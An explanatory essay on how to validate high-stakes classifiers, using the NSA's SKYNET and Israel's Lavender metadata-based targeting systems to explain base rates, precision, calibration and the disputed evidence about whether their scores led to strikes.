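# Validating high-stakes classifiers: lessons from machine-learning targeting based on communications metadata

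## Communications metadata, suspicion scores and measures of error

Communications metadata is what a phone or messaging network records about a communication apart from its content: who contacted whom, when, for how long, from which device and near which cell tower. Intelligence services collect these records in bulk, and some have used machine learning to score people based on them and select a few for surveillance, investigation or attack. The scoring program is a classifier, which sorts people by whether they belong to a class, such as couriers for an armed group. Validating a classifier means establishing how often it is right, and in what ways it is wrong, among the people its users intend to apply it to.

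Two such systems are publicly known. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), scored about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan by their similarity to those of a few known al-Qaeda couriers, according to leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). Lavender, an Israeli system, scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups, according to testimony that the Israeli military disputes.

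### From call records to features

Legal definitions of metadata are broad. The Home Office's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025), which governs how British intelligence services obtain this data in bulk, covers the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a communication, including the device's location, but not what people said or wrote. A record still counts as metadata when someone can infer something from the bare fact of a call, such as a link between two people. Suspicion scores are inferences of this kind made on a very large scale.

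A single phone record contains little information. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the logs of Togo's two mobile operators, which helped the government decide who should get emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. For each call, the logs recorded the caller's and recipient's numbers, the date and time, the duration and the identity of the cell tower. For each text message, they recorded much the same information, except the duration.

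A classifier cannot use the log directly, because one phone may have thousands of rows and another a dozen. Analysts therefore reduce the rows for each selector (an identifier, such as a phone number or SIM number, that stands in for a person) to a fixed list of measured properties called features. Suppose a phone received 40 calls in a month, made none, and appeared at 31 different towers. The analyst can replace its 40 rows with those three numbers and compare them with the same three for any other phone. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues computed between 857 and 1,042 features per subscriber, including the number and variety of contacts, the balance of incoming and outgoing calls, the number of distinct towers, and the distance over which the phone moved.

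The NSA derived its features with the same kind of arithmetic. One SKYNET deck published by The Intercept lists regular visits to places of interest, overnight trips, low use with incoming calls only, "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets, frequent powering down, and contacts or travelling companions in common with other selectors. Most of these are easy to derive. Networks log the SIM and the handset separately, so a new pairing reveals a swap. A phone normally signals the network when it switches off. Shared contacts are the numbers that appear on two contact lists. The courier-detection deck published by The Intercept used 80 features, and one slide shows that the known couriers appeared at more towers than typical Pakistani selectors did.

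None of these features measures membership in a group. A tower count depends on phone use as well as travel, since ordinary call logs record a phone's location only when it makes or receives a call or message. Low outgoing use also has ordinary explanations. The Togo team tested a similar measure, low spending on outgoing calls and texts, as a sign of poverty and found it a weak one, whereas the NSA deck treats low use with only incoming calls as suspicious. Analysts can learn what a feature indicates only from examples of people whose status is already known.

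### Training, scores and thresholds

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of research that estimates wealth from phone data, describes the usual workflow. Researchers obtain phone records and trustworthy measurements of what they want to predict, called labels, then compute features from the records and train a model. In Togo, the labels came from surveys of thousands of phone users, whose answers the researchers matched to the users' phone records. Training searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features, and researchers can then use that rule to score millions of people who were not surveyed.

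*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) shows how much metadata can reveal under good conditions. It reports the same experiment in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, with around 2,000 features and between 528 and 5,469 surveyed people per country. Among people left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual household assets ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo; for income it was close to zero. In the two countries with national samples, models did clearly better on the whole country than on its rural or urban part alone, which suggests that some of their apparent accuracy came from distinguishing urban from rural people. If a model separates couriers from the general public, part of its accuracy may likewise come from separating people who travel from people who stay at home.

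The NSA's courier slides report results from a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about features, such as whether a phone appeared at more than 30 towers and, if so, whether it only receives calls. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) adds randomness in two places. Each tree trains on a random resample of the examples, and at each question the algorithm can choose only from a small random group of features. The trees therefore tend to make different mistakes. Each tree votes, and the share of "positive" votes can serve as the score.

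A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being a positive, that is, a person who belongs to the class, only if the classifier is calibrated. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, give the standard definition: of all the cases that receive a predicted probability of 0.8, 80% are positive. A calibrated classifier can still fail to identify any positives. In a population with one positive per thousand, a program that gave everybody a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the positives from anyone else. Calibration is also easy to lose. If positives are much more common in the training examples than in the population, the scores will generally be too high for the population until someone corrects them. Uncalibrated scores can still rank people well enough to decide whom to look at first, but an official cannot tell from them how likely it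 is that the person at the top of the list is a positive.

Somebody must also choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. The choice often depends on practical limits. Togo's programme set its cut-off at 29% of the people in the eligible areas because that was how many it had money for. NSA slides from June 2012 on the sorting of leads, in The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE* (2014), describe a shortage of analysts' time. Analysts vetted leads manually, and lists ran from 50 to more than 10,000 potential leads. The remedy was to run a set of yes/no questions about behaviour against every identifier and sort the results into priority bands, with "highly adjustable thresholds" for further analysis. A budget or a workload can determine how long a list is, but measuring how many of the people on it belong there requires some definitions.

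### What the error rates measure

In an invented population of 10,000 people, 10 are positives and 9,990 are negatives. A classifier flags 8 of the positives and 100 of the negatives.

| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Five measures describe this table:

- The base rate is the share of positives in the whole population: 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%.
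- Recall is the share of positives whom the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of positives whom it does not flag: 2 of 10, or 20%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of negatives whom it flags: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are positives: 8 of 108, or about 7%.

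The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many negatives are flagged, but the false alarm rate is a share of all negatives and precision is a share of everyone flagged. This classifier correctly leaves 99% of negatives unflagged, yet 93% of the people it flags are negatives. An agency could truthfully report the 99% figure to a minister who would take it to mean that a flag is 99% reliable.

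The two are linked by the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate has a precision of about 90% when the base rate is 10%. Precision falls to 45% at a base rate of 1%, to 7% at 0.1% (the case in the table), and to less than 1% at 0.01%, even though the classifier distinguishes the two groups equally well in all four cases. Finding all ten positives in the table would raise precision only to 9%. For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, with recall still at 80%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

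Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier sorts correctly, is misleading here. The classifier in the table scores 98.98%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 99.9%, because it would classify all 9,990 negatives correctly and miss only the 10 positives.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research supported. With the threshold set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed the test, so its precision was about 0.5%. With a stricter threshold for failing someone, only 39 loyal employees failed and the test classified over 99.5% of all employees correctly, but it missed 8 of the 10 spies.

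The aid programme in Togo faced a much easier problem. Its positives were the poorest 29% of people. In the rural programme's evaluation, the phone-based model reached a precision of 47%, against about 30% for picking people at random. Recall was also 47%, because the researchers selected exactly as many people as there were positives, which made the numbers of wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions equal. The model missed about half of its targets but was still the best option the government had at the time, and an error meant a cash payment to the wrong person or none to the right one. Both the base rate and the consequences of error are different in a search for couriers.

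### Why these systems are hard to validate

We know every cell in the table above because its numbers are invented. In a real population, investigators have to find out who the positives are, and when positives are this rare, an ordinary sample contains too few of them. If investigators drew 1,000 people at random from the 10,000 above and established the truth about each, they would expect to find one positive, and about a third of the time they would find none, so they could not estimate recall. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues found that their wealth models improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed. To collect 1,000 positives by random survey at a base rate of 0.1%, a researcher would have to question about a million people and get honest answers from them.

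Couriers are unlikely to answer a survey honestly. They have every reason to deny their role and to change phones or habits when they learn what draws attention, whereas a poor farmer has no reason to conceal poverty from a survey that may bring aid. The National Research Council similarly concluded that countermeasures might degrade lie detector tests, particularly when used by serious adversaries with the incentive and means to do so. A classifier's recall on positives an agency already knows about may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on those who remain hidden.

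For most people, nobody ever learns whether the classification was correct. An article in Skeptical Inquirer (2005) recalls a polygraph examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to have made a mistake. His claim may well have been true. Examiners usually run such tests when other evidence is weak, so nothing else contradicts the result, and people who take the result as final seldom investigate further. A suspicion score can appear free of errors for the same reason. People below the threshold are not investigated, and those above it may face an investigation that assumes the score was right.

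Acting on a flag can also make it harder to check whether the flag was correct. Surveillance that a person notices, or an arrest, changes the behaviour that produced the score, and an arrest may prevent the act that would have confirmed it. An attack can end the inquiry altogether, because a dead person cannot answer questions and their phone stops producing records that might have shown an ordinary life.

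## What the systems were and whether their scores led to action

How accurate a classifier needs to be depends on what its users do with the scores. If analysts use them to decide whose phone records to read first, a list of mostly false positives may still save time. If the same list is used to choose whom to attack, most of the people attacked will have been wrongly flagged. An evaluator therefore has to establish what the builders wanted the system to find, and what happened to the people it flagged, before looking at any error rate.

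The publicly available NSA slides on SKYNET explain its method in some detail but contain very little about what its scores led to. Israeli officers have described how the army acted on Lavender's scores, but almost no technical documentation of that system is public.

### SKYNET in the NSA's own slides

The two SKYNET decks are among the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to journalists. The Intercept (2015) published them in May 2015 with some redactions. The NSA declined to answer the outlet's detailed questions about SKYNET, including how the agency uses information about the people the programme identifies.

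The courier-detection deck of 5 June 2012 describes an experiment in which NSA researchers started with a "handful of courier selectors" and tried to find others that "behave similarly". They were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Call chaining, which follows contacts from one number to the next starting from a known suspect, misses a courier who never phones anybody on the chain. According to the deck, published by The Intercept, the researchers instead scanned every selector that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. The number of people using those selectors is unknown because one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share one.

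The researchers called their results "preliminary" and wrote that much remained to be done. Some of the highest scorers were tasked selectors, which the NSA had already marked for surveillance, and the researchers considered this "hopefully indicative" that the detector would work outside the experiment. Others were untasked selectors with "interesting travel patterns", and the slides don't show whether anyone followed them up. The deck seems to describe research in progress, although the researchers had already run their classifiers on data from a whole country's phones.

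The second deck describes SKYNET as a research effort shared by five organisations within the NSA, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. The programme used bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. The American Civil Liberties Union dates its listing of The Intercept's copy of the deck to January 2007, but that cannot be right, because one slide shows journeys made in November 2011.

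Machine learning is a small part of this deck. "Courier machine learning models" is one line in a menu of analytics that also lists simple signs such as SIM swapping and overnight trips. Many of the examples are plain database queries for who travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards. One sample report concerns the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group, so the programme was looking for more than al-Qaeda's couriers. Anyone evaluating "SKYNET" has to decide which of these tools they mean, because a flaw in the courier model would not affect the travel queries, and an arrest that began with a travel query would not show that the courier model works.

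The deck in The Intercept also describes what analysts were supposed to do with the output. They were to examine travel reports for common routes and meeting places, find phones that had been at a meeting place at the right time, and check those phones for shared contacts and handsets. They were then to repeat this with the phones they found. They were also to look for "sidekicks", pairs of phones that travelled together to the destination city. According to a slide near the end, a "human in the loop" was needed to evaluate the travel reports, add value and set priorities.

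This process develops leads, and people have a real role in it. However, the checks on these slides rely on more phone metadata, so they offer limited protection against mistakes. They could reveal that two phones had been in the same place by chance, but they would be much less likely to clear someone who travels and makes calls like a courier for an innocent reason.

### Whether SKYNET's scores fed drone strikes

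Neither deck mentions drones, strikes or nominating anyone for attack; outside readers made that connection. In 2015 the national-security blog emptywheel described a system that starts with phone metadata and ends in dead "military aged males". In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued for that connection at length in the technology magazine Ars Technica, under a headline suggesting that SKYNET may have been killing thousands of innocent people.

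Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises an argument based on a flaw in how the NSA trained its algorithm. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who works on human rights abuses, said the flaw made the results unsound. Drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, and the US government had classified most of them as extremists. If the classifications came from an unsound algorithm, many of the dead may have been innocent.

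The weak point is the assumption that the scores led to strikes. Ball's criticism concerns the quality of the scores, and it could be correct even if no strike depended on one. The death toll also begins in 2004, eight years before NSA researchers described their courier results as preliminary, so SKYNET's courier model cannot account for all the deaths.

Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian the same month that nothing in the slides shows that the scores led to strikes, and that couriers are leads to follow. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, welcomed the reply, called the Ars Technica headline sensational, and noted that the article had relied on a single data scientist. An agency that kills a courier loses the chance to see whom he visits, and the hunt for Osama bin Laden supports Robbins on the value of couriers. As The Intercept recounts, the CIA used calling patterns to track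 a courier, who led it to bin Laden's hiding place.

That makes a policy of killing couriers on sight less likely, but it does not rule out strikes on some of them, and a lead can contribute to a later decision to attack. The slides name one high scorer, Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work took him along routes like a courier's. He was still in his post three years after the slides presented him as a success. He already had a number in a US terrorist watch-list database, so the score does not seem to have put him there. But Zaidan was a well-known journalist, so his survival is weak evidence of what might have happened to an unknown driver with the same score.

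Writers on SKYNET often quote Michael Hayden, who led the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009. In April 2014 he debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University, and Jeffery (2014) covered the event for the student newspaper in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life". Hayden agreed with the description and said, "We kill people based on metadata", according to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014). He added that "that's not what we do with this metadata", apparently meaning the records of Americans' phone calls under debate.

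Hayden was in a position to know, so his remark is good evidence that metadata had contributed to American killings abroad. It is not evidence about SKYNET, because he had left the CIA three years before the courier deck and did not mention machine learning. Metadata can also lead to a death without any suspicion score, by revealing where a known person's phone is. Geographical Imaginations discusses 2014 journalism about NSA units that located phones for the forces carrying out attacks. The informant said that strikes often relied on metadata analysis and phone tracking instead of agents on the ground, and that innocent people had died as a result. When a tracking unit makes a mistake, the attack hits whoever is near the phone, whereas a mistaken courier score would mean that the agency had chosen the wrong phone to begin with.

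### What the American lawsuits decided

Zaidan tried to establish the link in court. In March 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government, alleging that both were on a list of people it was prepared to kill. They also alleged that presidential guidance from 2013 covered designating targets from metadata alone, without knowing who the targets were.

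In June 2018 the district court dismissed Zaidan's part of the suit, Zaidan v. Trump. It accepted for the sake of argument that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found his allegation that he was also on a kill list speculative. The judge thought the two lists might be correlated. But the inference required assuming that everyone on the SKYNET list was also on the kill list, and Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. He did not appeal.

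The ruling confirms that the public record did not demonstrate a link, but it is weak evidence that no link existed. The court was deciding whether Zaidan had alleged enough to bring a case. It had not seen how the government chose its targets, and Zaidan could hardly have known which other people on a secret list had died.

Kareem instead based his claim on five air strikes that narrowly missed him in Syria in the summer of 2016. The district court let part of it proceed. When he asked for evidence of whether and why the United States had targeted him, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2019 the court dismissed the case. On appeal, Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, ruled against him because he had not plausibly alleged that any of the strikes was American or aimed at him. Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the same areas. The opinion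 did not reach the question of state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 (Reprieve, *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*, 2021). Neither journalist obtained any evidence about how the government uses suspicion scores.

The programme's later history is also unknown. The NSA did not respond when the website Spyscape asked whether it still used SKYNET or a variant of it.

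### Lavender in the officers' testimony

The claim that Lavender's scores led to attacks comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham (2024) reported their account in *‘Lavender’*, which revealed the system on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication that worked on the investigation with its sister outlet Local Call. According to the magazine, the officers had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting.

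The officers said Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. +972 Magazine reports that its formal purpose was to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 people. The army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war, and officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists with little checking.

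The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that Israeli officers reportedly set the threshold for marking someone, so they could lengthen or shorten the list without any change in the evidence about anyone on it.

Accounts from six people with direct experience support a claim about use much better than an inference from slides does, but readers cannot check what posts the six held or how much of the process each one saw. The Guardian published a parallel report, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Human Rights Watch did its own research and said it could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence.

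### The Israeli military's denials and the 2023 lecture

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded at once. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Elliott in *Expedient or Reckless?*, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF could attack. GZERO Media's *Israel’s lethal AI* reports that the IDF told CNN it was not using AI to identify terrorists.

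The IDF (2024) maintains this position in a longer account, updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects information about members of armed groups in Gaza and complements other ways of distinguishing them from civilians. Under IDF procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Being listed in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously.

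Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers' testimony. Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it holds information on suspected militants and that a human formally approves each target. The officers claimed that human approval counted for little in the first weeks, with checks as short as about 20 seconds, but they did not claim that a machine ordered strikes by itself. A description of the rules cannot refute their claim. The IDF's account also leaves open whether Lavender assigns scores to people. The IDF does acknowledge that Habsora, a related tool for buildings and other objects, suggests where analysts should look.

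Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the military is describing how the tools should work, while the officers are describing how people used them under pressure. He points out that the Israeli air force announced attacks on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, which left little time for careful review. The rate suggests haste but does not establish how many of the targets came from Lavender, and Elliott accepts that the military had probably validated some of them before the war. A former military lawyer who commented on the article objected that analysts should treat media reports from unnamed sources with extreme caution, because nobody can tell how much such sources know or whether they are biased.

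The most useful evidence against the claim that Lavender is only a database comes from a talk at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023, more than a year before +972's report. The speaker, introduced as Colonel Yoav, was the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a tool that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. The Jerusalem Post quotes his outline of the method, in which the unit starts from original subgroups, calculates their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features and ranks the results. This is effectively a suspicion score, and it is hard to reconcile with the statement that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists.

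Yoav did not call the tool Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes that it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The organisation identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model trains on some known positives and a large group whose status is unknown. Elliott instead supposes that people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds those who match. Yoav's description fits positive-unlabelled learning better. An evaluator would need to examine the training examples if Human Rights Watch is right, and the written criteria if Elliott is.

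He also said that the tool helped to produce 200 new targets during the ten-day war in Gaza in May 2021. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military successfully targeted at least two Hamas commanders with the help of these methods. A serving officer therefore publicly connected a scoring tool with attacks, although he did not describe the checks made between a score and an attack. His unit updated the system about 150 times during the war, roughly 15 times a day, so any accuracy figure from before the war would have described a different version.

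Press accounts of the lecture disagree about whom the tool searched. Ynetnews reports that it picked out the leaders of rocket units from a large pool of known militants. Israel Defense's version, and the phrase "finding new terrorists" that Human Rights Watch quotes, imply a search among people not yet under suspicion. Finding commanders among known militants is far easier, because the base rate is higher and anyone wrongly flagged is at least a suspected fighter. Success at that task would not show that the tool could safely search the general population.

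Disclosures from 2025 concern tools other than Lavender. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a large language model that Unit 8200 developed from intercepted Arabic conversations to answer analysts' questions about particular people. *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* (Ynetnews) reports that in October 2023 Israel used AI audio tools to locate Biari, a Hamas commander, from his intercepted communications. An air strike then killed him and dozens of others. Both tools analyze the content of communications, and the audio tool located a man whom Israel had already decided to kill. Neither report helps establish how Lavender scored people or how accurate it was.

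The table sets out how well the public evidence supports the main claims about use.

| Claim | Source | What contradicts or limits it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA scored about 55 million selectors to look for al-Qaeda couriers | 2012 deck in The Intercept | Nothing known; the researchers called their results preliminary | High |
| SKYNET's output went to analysts as leads | Second deck in The Intercept | The slides describe a workflow, not what analysts did in each case | Fairly high |
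| SKYNET's scores led to drone strikes | Grothoff and Porup, in Privacy International's summary | Neither deck mentions strikes; a court found the link to a kill list speculative | Low |
| The US has killed people based on metadata | Hayden, in ABC News | He named no programme and did not mention scores | High |
| Lavender scored people as suspected militants | Officers in Abraham; the 2023 lecture supports them | The IDF calls it a database; the lecture did not name the tool | Fairly high |
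| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks | Officers in +972 Magazine | The IDF says that its rules forbid sole reliance; Human Rights Watch could not document actual use | Medium |

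## Defining what counts as a correct match

Evaluators need to define a correct match before they can measure how often SKYNET or Lavender was right. It is easy to confuse the pattern a model detects, the name its developers give that pattern, and the facts that would justify acting against a person.

SKYNET's courier model detected phones whose use resembled that of a few known couriers' phones. Its makers said they were looking for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. An agency might need only a reasonable suspicion that a person would lead it to those leaders to justify watching him, but it would need much stronger evidence about his role to justify attacking him. According to the officers' testimony, Lavender detected people whose data resembled that of known militants, and officers called the people it marked "Hamas operatives". In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF defines a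 lawful target as an identified member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who directly participates in hostilities.

Each of these descriptions needs its own evidence. A driver who delivers vegetables can use his phone in a pattern similar to a courier's, and a man can carry a letter for an armed group without belonging to it. A test showing that a model recognises courier-like phones 90% of the time does not establish what share of their owners are couriers.

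The NSA researchers took the tasked selectors among their top scorers as a sign of success. According to The Intercept, the visible part of that list included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The NSA may have had reasons to watch all of them, but a Pakistani intelligence officer is not an al-Qaeda courier. Counting tasked selectors measures how far the model's choices overlap with the agency's existing interests, not how many couriers the model found.

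### Ahmad Zaidan under different definitions

In the slide deck published by The Intercept, the NSA researchers illustrated their results with the "highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore", which they identified as "PROB" Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief. "PROB" appears to mean "probably", so the researchers were not certain that the phone was his. The phone scored highest among those that had been to both cities, and phones outside that group may have scored higher. Writers often report that Zaidan had the highest score of all, as did even Martin Robbins, who defended the result in the Guardian.

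Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this slide. The Intercept wrote that the match "raises troubling questions" about identifying terrorist targets from metadata. *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), a post on the blog emptywheel, treats the match as a plain error because metadata had led the NSA to conclude wrongly that Zaidan was a terrorist. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

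Robbins regarded couriers as leads to follow. He considered the match a success because Zaidan had met bin Laden, travelled to see members of the group and carried messages from them. On this view, Zaidan's job as a journalist was irrelevant to whether the model had worked.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood, both of which the slide lists as his affiliations, but he did not deny the contacts. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he described journalists as "some sort of go-between" when two sides are not talking. Robbins described him similarly, but the two disagreed about whether the NSA should have been watching him.

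The Intercept recounts that a man with a half-covered face handed Zaidan a cassette of bin Laden's voice in 2002, and that somebody left another tape at his office gate in 2004. In letters found after his death, bin Laden discussed Zaidan as a journalist whom al-Qaeda could use. In August 2010 he told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary, but to keep out of the details of how it was run. That May he had warned that somebody might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings. Bin Laden evidently saw surveillance of Zaidan as a danger to himself, which supports Robbins on the intelligence value of the match but does not suggest that Zaidan was a member of al-Qaeda.

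The verdict on the match depends on which class the model was supposed to find:

| Definition of a positive | Was the match correct? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A phone used like the known couriers' phones | Yes, almost by definition | The score measures this similarity |
| A person in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders | Yes, if the phone was his | His interviews with bin Laden and the tapes he received |
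| A courier working for al-Qaeda's leaders | Unproven | He received messages meant for broadcast; nothing public shows that he carried them between members |
| A member of al-Qaeda | Probably not | His denial and bin Laden's letters, against a label that the slides do not explain |

Similarity of phone use is useless as a test, because any high scorer would pass it. Membership in al-Qaeda is the wrong standard for a model trained to find couriers, so Robbins has a good answer to emptywheel. But his own standard, contact with al-Qaeda, is also wider than the one in the deck, which describes a search for couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leadership. If contact is enough, every reporter with the same sources is a correct match, as Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, told The Intercept. An agency might want to find such people, but it should then report that it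 can find al-Qaeda's contacts, including reporters, and not that it can find couriers.

The words "member of Al-Qa'ida" on the slide do not settle the question either. The label seems to be older than the score, and the two could support each other only if there were good independent evidence for the label, which the slides do not contain. Zaidan told The Intercept that Syrian state television had also called him an al-Qaeda member, soon after he reported from a rebel stronghold in 2012. This is weak corroboration because neither government has published its reasons and the Syrian government was fighting the rebels he was reporting on.

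### The changing meaning of "Hamas operative"

Hamas governed Gaza, so its employees included police officers, rescue workers and civil servants. Lavender's formal purpose was to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but the people who built and used it seem to have applied the word "operative" more loosely. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which could teach the model to flag civilians. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants. Others might disagree about some of them, which is a reason to define "operative" in writing before training begins.

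Another source asked whether an operative includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong and has left. The officers do not seem to have agreed. One, A., said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two", which would include a man who had left 18 months earlier. A source said operatives were normally over 17, but this was not a condition, and Lavender marked some minors.

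The definition of an operative also changed during the war. B., a senior officer, told +972 Magazine that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". When the definition was broad, Lavender marked police officers and civil defence staff, who, he said, "don't really endanger soldiers". He also said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores.

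B. spoke of the definition and the threshold together, but they affect accuracy in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers investigate 1,000 flagged people and find 700 active members of the military wing, 120 police officers, civil defence workers and ministry employees, 80 former members and unpaid helpers, and 100 people with no connection to Hamas. If only active members of the military wing count as positives, precision is 70%. It rises to 82% if government employees count too, and to 90% if former members and helpers are also included. Widening the definition therefore raises measured precision without changing who is on the list. Lowering the threshold would add names and usually reduce precision.

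The best-known accuracy figure for Lavender depends on what counted as a correct match. +972 Magazine reports that a check found the system 90% accurate at identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Elsewhere in the same article, it concludes that 10% of the people marked were not in the military wing. The two statements agree only if affiliation meant membership of the military wing. If the reviewers also accepted police officers or helpers, more than 10% of the people marked were outside the military wing, but the published account doesn't show how many more.

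The IDF says that its legal policy on who may be attacked "did not change during the course of the war". But a label in a database can change even if the legal rule does not. The IDF and the officers disagree on the more important point, which is whether analysts applied the rule to each person or relied on the label instead. The officers also said that the army changed whom it chose to attack. Before the war, "human target" had meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home. Once it began, the term covered every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.

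Interviews with Israeli intelligence veterans, published in the London Review of Books in 2024, give some support to the claim that standards slipped. David, a reservist, said that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began. Many of the people it had been watching had no involvement in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now saw them as viable targets. His superiors wanted to show success, he said, "so they lowered their standards". David did not tie this to Lavender's scores, so his account concerns the general practice. Human Rights Watch points to broad official definitions in the West Bank, where the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for membership. It warns that similar definitions would bias a tool like Lavender if its builders used them, but it does not report that they did.

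The Israeli military has also kept a list with a narrower stated basis. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the two military wings. Sources said it drew on the groups' own internal documents, though Middle East Eye notes that the news organisations had not seen or verified those documents. The difference between this total and Lavender's 37,000 does not show that Lavender missed about 10,000 militants, because the two lists used different definitions and no public source gives the number of names that appear on both.

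A loose label can also affect how a decision looks afterwards. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The word "operative" could add to that appearance, because it suggests a fighter even when the people who assembled the data had counted a rescue worker as one.

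### Phones and the people who use them

The NSA researchers used seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards as examples, and they scored selectors. Lavender scored people, but drew partly on phone data. To link a phone to a person, an analyst has to assume that the person was using it when the network made the records and is still using it when somebody acts on the score. People lend, sell and inherit phones, and they do so more often in a war.

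B. told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". That estimate is one officer's impression, and the article gives no count. Other sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who used a device that had once belonged to an operative, or who shared an operative's name and nickname. The general problem is well established, however, and Human Rights Watch also concluded that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a conflict zone.

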